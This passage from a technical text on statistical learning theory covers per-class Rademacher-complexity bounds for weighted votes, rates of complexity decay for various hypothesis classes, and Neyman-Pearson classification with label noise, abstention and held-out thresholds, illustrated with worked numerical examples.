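$$L_+ = \frac{(1-\kappa_-)(\tilde L_+ - \kappa_+) + \kappa_+(\tilde L_- - \kappa_-)}{1-\kappa_+-\kappa_-}.$$

Both noisy errors have positive coefficients when κ₊ + κ₋ is below 1, so upper bounds on them give an upper bound on L₊. When 5% of labels are flipped, the correction multiplies the gap for the examples labelled positive by 1.48 and adds 0.48 times the gap for those labelled negative. In practice one has to estimate the noise rates, and errors in those estimates add to the bound. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) studies limits on the errors of particular classes when labels are noisy, and its analysis also uses Rademacher complexity.

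The correction also assumes that the mislabelled negatives are typical negatives. If annotators mostly mislabel borderline scans, the negatives among the examples labelled positive do not follow P₋, and the formula can underestimate or overestimate L₊.

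## When complexity shrinks as one over the square root of the sample

The bounds in the running example shrink as the sample grows because Massart's lemma makes R_n(H) fall like 1/√n. For infinite classes, theorems often take this rate as an assumption:

$$R_n(H) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{for every } n,$$

where B is a constant that does not grow with n. Weighted votes inherit the assumption from H, because conv(H) has the same complexity. The standard bound becomes

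$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + \frac{2B}{\rho\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of examples then halves everything the bound adds to the margin loss, and the bound depends on H only through the number B. For the 1,000 weak hypotheses of the running example, Massart's lemma gives B = √(2 ln 1,000) ≈ 3.72.

### Classes that meet the assumption

**VC classes.** By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d labels n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, and Massart's lemma then bounds its complexity by √(2d ln(en/d)/n). This doesn't quite fit the assumed form B/√n with B constant, because the logarithm grows with n. With d = 9, the factor in place of B is about 12 at 10,000 examples and 15 at a million.

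Dudley's bound has no logarithm because it uses a finer argument called chaining. Chaining approximates each hypothesis by a member of a small finite set, then corrects the approximation in steps, each of which halves the share of points where it is still wrong. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Younes, 2025) gives the bound this needs. For any n, a set of at most order d(4e)^d (1/ε)^(d−1) hypotheses is enough for every member of the class to disagree with one of them on at most a share ε of the points. The k-th correction is therefore one of about 2^(dk) functions, and it is non-zero on only about a 2^(−k) share of the points. By Massart's lemma, it adds at most about √(dk · 2^(−k)/n) to the complexity. These terms sum to a constant times √(d/n), so B is a constant times √d.

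For the threshold rules from the introduction, we can find B almost exactly. The running sum of the random signs from left to right is a random walk, and the best cut-off is at its lowest point. On a large sample, the complexity is therefore about 1.6/√n, so B is about 1.6. This is less than half the figure for 1,000 arbitrary hypotheses, even though the class of threshold rules is infinite.

**Decision trees of fixed size.** A tree's output is a fixed Boolean function of the tests at its nodes. Bartlett and Mendelson show that the complexity of such a function is at most twice the sum of the complexities of the tests, when complexity is measured with normal random variables in place of random signs. So if the number of nodes is fixed, the complexity of the trees shrinks at the same rate as that of the tests. If there are finitely many tests, we can also count the trees. With three nodes,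 four leaves and 1,000 possible tests at each node, there are 1,000³ × 2⁴, or 16 billion, possible trees, and Massart's lemma gives B = 6.9.

**Linear functions of bounded norm.** Take all functions w·x whose weight vector w has length at most Λ, on inputs of length at most r. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of the vector Σσ_i x_i, so the score is Λ/n times the length of that vector. In the expected square of this length the cross terms vanish, because σ_i σ_j averages to zero for different examples, and what remains is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, at most nr². Hence

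$$R_n(H) \le \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sqrt{n r^2} = \frac{\Lambda r}{\sqrt n}.$$

B is Λr, however many features the inputs have. When the inputs all have length r, the resulting bound is within a constant factor of the true complexity, because *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) gives a matching lower bound.

**Kernel classes.** A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. Bartlett and Mendelson apply the same calculation to those vectors. The squared length of the feature vector of x is K(x, x), so B is Λ times the square root of the largest value of K(x, x). For the common Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) is always 1, so B equals Λ.

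**Networks of bounded weights.** Consider a network with one hidden layer, k inputs between −1 and 1, and output Σ_j w_j φ(v_j·x). The activation function φ has slope at most s, the absolute values of the output weights w_j sum to at most 1, and those in each v_j sum to at most V. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the one-over-root-n rate for this class with an unspecified constant. When φ is odd, as the hyperbolic tangent is, the tools from the proof of the standard bound supply the constant. The network is a weighted vote among its hidden units, so its complexity is that of one unit. Contraction removes φ at a cost of s. The remaining linear function does best by putting all its weight V on one input, with either sign, which leaves a choice among 2k functions. Massart's lemma then gives

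$$B = sV\sqrt{2\ln(2k)}.$$

The width of the network does not appear. With 784 inputs, s = 1 and V = 10, B is about 38.

### Why no useful class does better

Suppose H contains some h with outputs −1 and +1 and also its opposite −h. The better of the two scores against the random signs is |Σσ_i h(x_i)|/n, and the sum has the same distribution as a sum of n coin flips. Khinchin's inequality bounds its average size from below. *Permutational Rademacher Complexity* (2015) uses the inequality for a pair of constant functions, and here it gives

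$$R_n(H) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

On two points this is 1/2, the value in the earlier table. On large samples the pair's complexity is about 0.8/√n, so no class containing such a pair can have B below about 0.8.

The two hypotheses need not be opposites. If their outputs are −1 and +1 and they disagree on a share q of the points, the better of their scores averages at least √(q/(2n)), because the points where they agree add the same amount to both scores. A class's complexity can shrink faster than 1/√n only if its members become indistinguishable as the sample grows, which leaves training nothing to choose between. The faster rates for votes with uniformly large margins come from the absence of small margins in the sample, not from a smaller R_n(H).

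### Smooth functions and growing trees

Some classes are so rich that their complexity falls more slowly than 1/√n. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions "desymmetrization", which runs the symmetrisation step backwards to obtain a lower bound. For hypotheses with values in [−1, 1], the expected largest difference between a hypothesis's average on the sample and its true average is at least R_n(H)/2 − 1/(2√n). When the complexity falls more slowly than 1/√n, this difference does too, so the slow rate is not due to a weakness of the proof.

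The classical case is the class of smooth functions of k variables on a unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order s are at most 1. Younes quotes a theorem that the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate them all to within ε is at most of order (1/ε)^(k/s). Chaining adds up the square root of this logarithm over all scales ε. When k is below 2s, the total is finite and the complexity is of order 1/√n. When k is above 2s, the sum diverges at small scales, and stopping it at the best scale gives a complexity of order n^(−s/k).

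A direct construction shows that this slower rate is real. If the cube is divided into n equal cells with side n^(−1/k), a smooth function can rise or fall to a height of order n^(−s/k) within each cell and return to zero at the edges. When n points fall uniformly at random, about 37% of the cells hold exactly one point, and in each of those cells the function can take the sign that matches the point's coin flip. The complexity is therefore at least a constant times n^(−s/k). With ten variables and one derivative, it falls like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times at the one-over-square-root rate.

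Trees that grow with the sample break the assumption that complexity shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose a tree splits on one feature and its L leaves cut the sample into L runs of equal length. It can fit random signs by giving each leaf the majority sign of its run, and its average correlation with the signs is then about 0.8√(L/n). With L fixed, this is the usual rate. With L equal to √n, it is 0.8/n^(1/4), and halving the complexity takes 16 times the data. Many programs keep splitting until the leaves reach a minimum size. If that size is ten examples, the correlation is the average absolute value of a sum of ten random signs, divided by ten, which is 0.246 at every sample size. At a margin of 0.3, the complexity term of a vote over such trees is at least 1.6.

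Bartlett and Mendelson give a bound for a single tree that penalizes small leaves less. Each leaf adds to the training error either the share of the sample that it classifies correctly or a penalty proportional to the tree's depth and the complexity of its tests, whichever is smaller. A tree with a few large leaves and many small ones can therefore have a useful bound. If every leaf is small enough to add its share instead of the penalty, the shares sum to the tree's training accuracy, so the total is 1 and the bound is useless.

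### Networks that fit random labels

One direct test of a network's complexity is to train it on random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.8% on the test images, which is chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images and 85.8% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, the larger Inception V3 learned 95.2% of the random labels, and about 90% with explicit regularisers.

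Zhang and colleagues concluded that the complexity of these networks is about 1, so the bound adds at least 1 to the training error and guarantees nothing. Their experiments used multi-class problems, so extending the result to binary labels is an inference, though a natural one. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension and therefore meets the assumption. But a complexity near 1 on 50,000 images means that B is at least √50,000, or about 224, and the 1/√n decline begins only with far more than 50,000 images. The experiment shows that the bound over the entire class is uninformative, even for networks that did well on true labels.

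One response is to consider only the functions that training reaches. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) examined self-adaptive training, which lets a network adjust the training labels as it learns. Networks trained this way could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 images, and their estimated complexity fell towards zero as the training set grew. This estimate uses the fit that the optimiser found, while the definition uses the best fit in the class, so the optimiser's failure to fit random labels suggests low complexity but does not prove it.

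Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured random-label fitting during ordinary training in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each image a fixed random label as well as its true one, and attached a single extra layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, this layer eventually predicted about 70% of them correctly. It had almost no accuracy on features from the network's first block and much more on features from later blocks. The standard regularisers dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered random-label accuracy on another network.

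They then penalised the network for features that allow such predictions, and the accuracy on random labels fell to chance. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but on the smaller data set CIFAR-100, with a different network, it fell even under weak penalties. Becker and colleagues treat random-label accuracy as a stand-in for Rademacher complexity. It is a loose one, because it measures how well one layer fits noise using features already trained on the true labels, rather than how well the whole class can fit noise. The experiments also do not measure how random-label accuracy changes with n, which is what the assumption is about.

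### Weight norms that grow with the sample

The formula for networks of bounded weights suggests restricting the class to networks whose weights stay below some limit. The limit must not depend on n, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that in ordinary training it does. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one example per update. They stopped each run when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, so that runs with different sample sizes were comparable.

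The test error fell like n^(−0.43), close to the one-over-root-n rate. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector) grew in proportion to n. Nagarajan and Kolter put the measured weights into two published bounds, both of the form B/(ρ√n) with B computed from the norms. The bounds grew like n^0.68, so B grew like n^1.18, faster than the √n in the denominator.

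The distance between the weights learned from two independent samples also grew with n, so centring the ball at a different fixed point would not stop its radius from growing. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether explicit limits on the weights would fix them. They also constructed examples in which gradient descent generalises well but every two-sided uniform bound of this kind is close to 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that training produces, so a better choice of B cannot help in those examples.

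A vote over networks can still satisfy the assumption if training enforces a weight limit chosen before seeing the data, but the limit may increase the margin loss.

### Each class needs its own constant

The bound on L₊ contains the complexity of H on n₊ points drawn from the positives' distribution P₊, so the assumption has to hold for P₊. Knowing that it holds for the full data gives something weaker. As the comparison of splitting with division showed, the complexity on the positives is at most n/n₊ times the complexity on the full sample. If the complexity on the full sample is at most B/√n, then with p = n₊/n

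$$\hat R_{n_+}(H) \le \frac{n}{n_+}\cdot\frac{B}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\cdot\frac{B}{\sqrt{n_+}}.$$

The constant for the positives can therefore be larger by a factor of 1/√p. If the positives become rarer as the sample grows, so that n₊ grows only like √n, the right-hand side does not shrink.

The factor 1/√p is necessary. Suppose all weak hypotheses output −1 on every negative and differ only on the positives, where B is 3.72. The negatives then don't affect the choice of h, so the full sample has the smaller constant 3.72 × √0.1 = 1.18. Using 1.18 for the 1,000 positives would give a complexity of 0.037, when the true value may be as high as 0.118.

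Kalan and colleagues avoid the problem with their Assumption 1, which requires the complexity to be at most B/√m for every sample size m and every distribution of the inputs. The same B therefore covers P₊ and P₋. They define complexity with an absolute value, which only makes the requirement stricter. For hypotheses with outputs −1 and +1, the requirement holds for some B exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, for any m we can spread a distribution evenly over a shattered set much larger than m. A sample of m points from this distribution hardly ever repeats a point, so H fits nearly every labelling of the sample.

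Linear functions meet the requirement only if every input has length at most r. A limit on the average length is not enough. For a given sample, the constant is Λ times the root mean square length of the inputs. If 90% of the examples are negatives of length 1 and 10% are positives of length 10, the constant is 3.3Λ for the full sample and 10Λ for the positives. The bound for linear classifiers by Cortes and colleagues therefore has a separate length limit for each class, and the bound in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* also uses a separate measure of the features in each class.

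### What the rate implies for margins and sample sizes

Cao and colleagues use the assumption to divide the available margin between two classes. Moving a classifier's threshold adds margin to one class and takes the same amount from the other, so the sum ρ₊ + ρ₋ stays fixed. Minimising 1/(ρ₊√n₊) + 1/(ρ₋√n₋) under this constraint gives margins proportional to n₊^(−1/4) and n₋^(−1/4). For 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, the positives' margin should be 1.73 times the negatives'. Splitting a total margin of 0.6 this way instead of equally lowers the average of the two complexity terms in the running example from 0.52 to 0.49. The fourth root depends on the assumption; if the complexity fell like n^(−1/10) instead, the ratio would be only 1.12.

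The assumption also turns a target into a sample size. For the complexity term in the bound on L₊ to be at most ε, we need

$$\frac{2B}{\rho\sqrt{n_+}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n_+ \ge \Big(\frac{2B}{\rho\,\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

The table gives the number of positives needed for ε = 0.05.

| Class H | B | Positives needed at margin 0.3 | Positives needed at margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
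| One hypothesis and its opposite | 0.8 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| Linear functions with Λr = 1 | 1 | 18,000 | 160,000 |
| Threshold rules on one feature | 1.6 | 45,000 | 410,000 |
| 1,000 weak hypotheses | 3.72 | 250,000 | 2.2 million |
| Trees with three nodes, 1,000 tests | 6.9 | 840,000 | 7.5 million |
| Network with 784 inputs, V = 10 | 38 | 26 million | 240 million |

If one example in ten is positive, the full sample must contain about 2.5 million examples to include the 250,000 positives needed for the 1,000 weak hypotheses at a margin of 0.3. With that many positives, the confidence term is below 0.003, so it hardly matters.

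Halving the margin or the tolerated excess quadruples the number of examples required. Going from a thousand weak hypotheses to a million only doubles it, since B² is proportional to ln|H|. If B is known only for the full data, the number grows by another factor of 1/p, because it depends on the square of the constant for the positives. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but a vote may reach a low error on the positives with far fewer examples.

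When the complexity of a function class shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the square becomes a higher power. If the complexity is B/n^(1/10), as for smooth functions of ten variables, the exponent is 10. Even with B = 1, the formula then requires about 10²¹ positives at a margin of 0.3.

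## Learning a vote that keeps one class's error below a limit

The per-class bounds hold for every vote, however we find it. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, we can search only among the votes whose error on one class is at most α, and choose the one with the smallest error on the other class. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the problem for two known distributions. Their rule labels x positive when x is more than k times as likely under P₊ as under P₋, with k set so that a share α of the negatives are labeled positive. In machine learning we don't know either distribution and have to work from samples.

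The error kept below the limit here is L₋, as in Rigollet and Tong. The labels are arbitrary, so a doctor who wants to limit missed tumours would label malignant tumours −1.

A classifier trained in the ordinary way can do badly on the class that matters most. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, used gene measurements from 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, of whom 56 were at high risk. They trained on 41 high-risk and 123 low-risk patients, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

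| Method | High-risk patients classed as low-risk | Low-risk patients classed as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 31% | 15% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 53% | 10% |
| Support vector machine | 60% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues, limit 5% | 3.8% | 76% |

Their own method kept the error within the limit on average, but it put three quarters of the low-risk patients in the high-risk group. One could instead give one mistake more weight than the other. Zhao and colleagues object that people may disagree about the weights, or may think it wrong to put a number on the harm of a missed illness.

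### Allowing a small overshoot

According to Rigollet and Tong, Cannon and colleagues began the theory in 2002. Their procedure picks the classifier with the smallest training error on the positives among those whose training error on the negatives is at most α + ε₀/2. With enough data and with high probability, the chosen classifier has L₋ ≤ α + ε₀, and its L₊ exceeds the lowest L₊ of any classifier with L₋ ≤ α by at most some ε₁. Scott and Nowak derived further guarantees in the same framework in 2005.

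Let h* be the best classifier with a true L₋ of at most α. By a uniform bound on the negatives, its training error on them is at most α + ε₀/2, which the slack allows, so h* is among the candidates. The chosen classifier therefore has no more training errors on the positives than h* does. By a uniform bound on the positives, its true error on them is then lower than that of h* or close to it.

Suppose we choose a single weak hypothesis from the 1,000 in the running example, with α = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give ε₀ = 0.050 and ε₁ = 0.150 at 95% confidence. With the limit set at 5%, we can therefore guarantee only that the error on the negatives is at most 10%, and the error on the positives may be up to 15 points above the best possible.

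### Why a stricter training limit can fail

To guarantee L₋ ≤ α itself, we could demand a training error somewhat below α. Rigollet and Tong use an example with two weak hypotheses to show that this can increase L₊, however many examples we have. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] in both classes. Hypothesis h₁ always outputs −1, and h₂ outputs +1 for x ≤ α and −1 otherwise. The vote gives weight λ to h₁ and 1 − λ to h₂, so its score is 1 − 2λ for x ≤ α and −1 elsewhere.

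| Weight λ on h₁ | Score for x ≤ α | L₋ | L₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Positive | α | 1 − α |
| Exactly 1/2 | Zero (a tie, counted as a mistake) | α | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Negative | 0 | 1 |

A vote with L₋ = α can have L₊ = 1 − α, but every vote with L₋ strictly below α misses all the positives. Tightening the limit even slightly therefore raises L₊ by α. The same happens with training errors whenever at least a share α of the training negatives have x ≤ α. Rigollet and Tong prove that the probability of this is at least min(α, 1/4), and in large samples it is about one half.

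### Rigollet and Tong's classifier

Rigollet and Tong replace the zero-one loss with a surrogate φ, a continuous, convex and non-decreasing function with φ(0) = 1. A negative example with score f(x) has loss φ(f(x)), and a positive one has loss φ(−f(x)). Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss on a class is at least the error on it. Write L₋^φ and L₊^φ for the expected losses on the two classes, with hats for their training values. Their classifier is the vote that solves

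$$\min_{f \in \mathrm{conv}(H)} \hat L_+^{\varphi}(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat L_-^{\varphi}(f) \le \alpha - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n_-}}, \qquad \kappa = 4\sqrt2\, s\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}},$$

where M is the number of weak hypotheses and s the steepest slope of φ on [−1, 1]. Both the objective and the constraint are convex, so standard software can solve the problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote that meets the tightened limit has L₋ ≤ L₋^φ ≤ α.

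The proof bounds the largest gap between L₋^φ and its training value over all votes, in either direction. Call this gap D. The standard proof bounds the average of D and then adds a confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality. Rigollet and Tong instead apply symmetrisation and contraction inside an exponential, which yields the average and the confidence term together. For any u > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{uD} \le \mathbb{E}\exp\Big(4su\,\sup_{f}\Big|\frac1{n_-}\sum_i\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big|\Big) = \mathbb{E}\exp\Big(4su\,\max_{h\in H}\Big|\frac1{n_-}\sum_i\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big|\Big).$$

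Symmetrisation and contraction contribute a factor of 2 each, apart from the slope s. The equality holds because a vote never fits the signs better than its best member. The maximum involves 2M sums, counting both signs, and as in Massart's lemma each contributes at most exp(8s²u²/n₋). By Markov's inequality,

$$P(D > t) \le 2M\exp\Big(\frac{8s^2u^2}{n_-} - ut\Big).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at u = n₋t/(16s²), where it is 2M exp(−n₋t²/(32s²)). This equals δ when t = κ/√n₋, so a vote whose training loss is at most α − κ/√n₋ has an expected loss of at most α.

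The tightened limit raises the error on the positives only slightly, as measured by the surrogate, and this is where convexity matters. Let g(a) be the smallest L₊^φ among votes with L₋^φ ≤ a. If we mix two votes in equal parts, the losses of the mixture are at most the averages of theirs, so g is convex. It is also non-increasing and lies between 0 and φ(1). If some vote reaches α − ν₀, a convex function with these limits can't be steeper than φ(1)/(ν₀ − ν) at α − ν, so

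$$g(\alpha - \nu) - g(\alpha) \le \varphi(1)\,\frac{\nu}{\nu_0-\nu}.$$

With ν = 2κ/√n₋, and a uniform bound on the positives, Rigollet and Tong conclude that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the solution's L₊^φ exceeds the best possible value by at most

$$\frac{4\varphi(1)\kappa}{\nu_0\sqrt{n_-}} + \frac{2\kappa}{\sqrt{n_+}}, \qquad\text{provided } n_- \ge \Big(\frac{4\kappa}{\nu_0}\Big)^2.$$

Here ν₀ is the distance from α down to the smallest L₋^φ that any vote reaches, so it is at most α.

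The two-hypothesis example remains a problem despite this result. With the hinge loss, φ(u) = max(0, 1 + u), the expected loss is 2α(1 − λ) on the negatives and 2 − 2α(1 − λ) on the positives. Tightening the limit by ν raises the surrogate loss on the positives by only ν, as the theorem guarantees. But it also forces λ above 1/2, so the vote misses every positive. The guarantee covers only the surrogate loss, whose excess can be small even when the excess in L₊ is large. Zhao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the negative result, which they say led Tong to estimate the two densities directly in 2013.

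### The number of negatives required

For M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the hinge loss, whose slope is 1, κ is 18.4. With a limit of 5%, the right-hand side of the constraint is negative unless n₋ is at least (κ/0.05)², or 135,637. No vote can satisfy the constraint with fewer negatives, because the loss can't be negative. With the 9,000 negatives of the running example, the smallest limit we could impose is 19%. If we wanted to protect the rare class instead, which has 1,000 examples, the smallest limit would be 58%.

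The guarantee for the positives needs even more data, at least 2.17 million negatives. With that many, its first term is 2, the largest value the hinge loss can take. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 870 million.

The hinge loss has another drawback for weighted votes. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so 1 + f(x) is never negative and the hinge loss is linear in f. For weak hypotheses with outputs −1 and +1, L₋^φ is therefore twice the weighted average of the members' errors on the negatives, whether or not the members correct one another's mistakes. A limit of 0.05 requires that average to be at most 2.5%. The problem becomes a linear program with one constraint besides the rule that the weights sum to 1. Such a program has a solution with at most two members, and a vote of two hypotheses with unequal weights always follows the heavier one.

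This linearity also allows a much simpler proof. The gap for a vote is the weighted average of its members' gaps, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 1,000 hypotheses suffice. They replace 18.4 with √(2 ln(M/δ)) = 4.45, so about 7,900 negatives are enough for a non-negative limit.

Rigollet and Tong also mention the logit loss, log₂(1 + e^u), and the exponential loss, e^u. On scores of −1 or more, these are at least 0.45 and 0.37, respectively, so no vote can satisfy a limit of 0.05 under either loss. A steeper hinge, max(0, 1 + u/ρ), also fits their definition. It is zero for every negative with a margin of at least ρ, and it favors votes whose members correct one another. Its slope is 1/ρ, so for ρ = 0.3, κ is 61 and the constraint requires 1.5 million negatives. The constants of the standard bound would reduce this to about 360,000.

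### Limiting both errors by abstaining

Kalan and colleagues limit both errors, L₋ to α₋ and L₊ to α₊, and let the classifier abstain. The classifier learns one region for each class. It predicts positive if x lies only in the positive region, predicts negative if x lies only in the negative region, and abstains where the regions overlap. An example counts as an error if it lies outside the region of its own class, so larger regions mean fewer errors and more abstentions. The aim is to abstain as rarely as possible while keeping both errors within their limits.

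For each class the learner fits a score that is non-negative inside the region, and it replaces the errors with a surrogate loss as Rigollet and Tong do. Theorem 4 rests on the one-over-root-n assumption, with a single B for every distribution. Writing s for the slope of the surrogate and C for an upper bound on its values, let

$$\varepsilon(m) = \frac{4sB}{\sqrt m} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

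The learner minimises a surrogate for the abstention rate on the training data, and it allows each class's training loss to exceed its limit by ε(n₊) or ε(n₋). With probability about 1 − δ, the true errors satisfy

$$L_+ \le \alpha_+ + 2\varepsilon(n_+), \qquad L_- \le \alpha_- + 2\varepsilon(n_-),$$

and the surrogate abstention rate exceeds the best possible by an amount of order 1/√n. The proof splits the sample by label and then follows the argument of Cannon and colleagues, since the slack keeps the best pair of regions among the candidates. The counts n₋ and n₊ (n₀ and n₁ in the paper) each affect only their own class's limit. The abstention rate depends on all n examples because every example counts towards it, whatever its label. For votes over the 1,000 weak hypotheses with the hinge loss, the overshoot 2ε is 0.39 for the 9,000 negatives and 1.18 for the 1,000 positives, so the theorem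 guarantees nothing about L₊.

Kalan and colleagues also show that some slack is unavoidable. Their example has two points, a and b. A share α₋ of the negatives lie at a and the rest at b, while a share α₊ of the positives lie at b and the rest at a. The regions {b} for negatives and {a} for positives meet both limits exactly and do not overlap. If the errors must be strictly below the limits, both regions have to contain both points, so the classifier always abstains.

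Randomizing can remove the overshoot ε that the theorem allows above the limit α. The learner keeps its region for a class with probability α/(α + ε) and otherwise uses a region that contains everything. The error, averaged over this random choice, is then at most α. The extra abstention is at most ε/(α + ε) for each class. With a limit of 0.05 and an overshoot of 0.05, the learner discards its region half the time, and the extra abstention for each class is at most one half.

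Kalan and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks and linear models instead of votes, with both limits at 0.05. They tried two surrogates for abstention. One adds the losses of the two scores, and the other multiplies them, which gives a smaller penalty when either score rejects the point. They compared both with Lei's 2014 method, which applies cut-offs to estimated class probabilities. The table gives test abstention rates, averaged over ten runs, for networks trained with the hinge loss.

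| Data | Lei's method | Sum | Product | Larger class error, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral column (patients) | 35% | 31% | 26% | 5.4% |
| Gamma-ray telescope (simulated) | 60% | 51% | 43% | 4.9% |
| Brain signals, one subject | 23% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Nasal and oral vowels | 56% | 53% | 45% | 5.5% |
| Electric motor faults | 28% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Synthetic Gaussian data | 60% | 51% | 41% | 6.1% |

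The product version abstained less than Lei's method on all six data sets. On five of them, its error on at least one class was slightly over the limit, which may explain part of its advantage.

On the vertebral data, the theorem's bound is far above the measured error. The data cover 310 patients, 100 of them normal, and each run trained on 217, including about 70 normal ones. With the product surrogate, the average test error was 4.7% on normal patients and 5.4% on pathological ones. For 70 cases, the confidence part of 2ε alone is 0.37, even if we set C to its smallest possible value of 1 and drop the complexity term. The bound on the error for normal patients is therefore at least 42%, compared with a measured error of about 5%. For the 147 pathological training cases, the same calculation gives a bound of at least 31%. The measured error on normal patients is rough, because each run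 tested only 30 of them. A single mistake changed it by 3.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A much smaller sample is enough if we stop asking for a bound that covers every vote. Train a vote f on part of the data, and keep m negatives out of training. Sort their scores and label a new example positive only if its score is above the k-th largest of them. The error L₋ exceeds α only if fewer than k of the m held-out scores fall in the top share α of the negatives' score distribution. The probability of this is at most

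$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

With k = 1, the threshold is the largest held-out score and the formula reduces to (1 − α)^m. For α = 0.05, this falls below 0.05 at m = 59. So 59 held-out negatives are enough, while Rigollet and Tong's constraint needs 135,637 for the same guarantee. The vote does not depend on the held-out scores, so H, the margins and the number of voters have no effect on the result.

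With more held-out examples, the threshold can be less extreme. Suppose we want to protect the rare class of the running example and hold out 200 of its 1,000 examples. The rule can then misclassify four of the 200, or 2%, and still guarantee an error of at most 5% on that class with 95% confidence. However, this leaves only 800 examples of the class for learning the vote.

In 2018, Tong, Feng and Li built a general method that sets thresholds on held-out data. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (Simić, 2020) describes it as a wrapper that splits the data several times, trains a classifier on one part of each split, sets the threshold on the other, and combines the results. It works with any algorithm that produces a score. It controls the limited error with high probability, even when the scores separate the classes badly, because the threshold then moves until few examples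 get a positive label. It does not guarantee that the other error is near the best possible.

Zhao and colleagues also use ordered scores to set their threshold. Their neuroblastoma dataset has too few high-risk patients to guarantee with 95% confidence that the error stays within the 5% limit. Even if all 41 high-risk training patients had been used only to set the threshold, the most cautious choice would exceed the limit with probability 0.95⁴¹, or 12%. The 3.8% in their table is an average over splits.

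A guarantee on the average error needs even fewer held-out examples. With 19 held-out negatives and the threshold at the largest score, a new negative is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, so the average error is 1/20. However, the error is above 5% in 38% of draws of those 19. Simić gives a version of this guarantee that contains a counting error. He states that more than 1/α held-out examples suffice if we label x positive when at most a share α of them score as high as x. With 21 examples and α = 0.05, a new negative is labeled positive if it ranks first or second among 22, which happens 9.1% of the time. Including the new example in the count fixes this, as Dümbgen and colleagues do in earlier work that Simić cites.

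With many held-out examples, the slip hardly matters. Simić took a neural network that judges whether a small sample comes from a normal distribution and set its thresholds using 32,625 held-out cases per class. At a limit of 5%, the errors on new test data were 4.9% on one class and 5.3% on the other. On a set of distributions unlike those in training, the false-positive rate exceeded the limit for samples of 90 and 100 elements. Like all the bounds, the held-out guarantee requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

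### What weak hypotheses must achieve on each class

Changing a vote's threshold can only trade one class's error for the other's. To make both errors small, the weak hypotheses have to contain enough information about the two classes. For the overall error, it is enough that some weak hypothesis has a positive edge for each reweighting of the data. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding condition for separate limits on false positives and false negatives.

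Their errors are joint probabilities: the false-positive error is the probability that an example is negative and the hypothesis labels it positive, and the false-negative error is defined in the same way. Suppose that on every distribution of examples a weak learner finds a hypothesis with a false-positive error of at most z₁ and a false-negative error of at most z₂. Boosting can turn such a learner into an arbitrarily accurate one exactly when

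$$\sqrt{z_1} + \sqrt{z_2} < 1.$$

Otherwise a biased coin meets the same limits, and no combination of coins predicts anything. To see this, let q be the share of positives and p the probability that the coin comes up positive. The coin's errors are p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. Both are within the limits for some p if

$$\frac{z_1}{1-q} + \frac{z_2}{q} \ge 1.$$

The left-hand side is smallest at q = √z₂/(√z₁ + √z₂), where it equals (√z₁ + √z₂)². So if √z₁ + √z₂ ≥ 1, the coin can meet the limits at every q, as long as the learner first estimates q from the data.

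A weak learner can therefore be useful even with a total error above one half. With z₁ = 0.01 and z₂ = 0.8, the square roots add up to 0.994, so boosting works in principle, although the hypotheses may be wrong 81% of the time. Limits of 1/4 and 1/4 allow a total error of only one half, but their square roots add up to 1, and random guessing can meet them.

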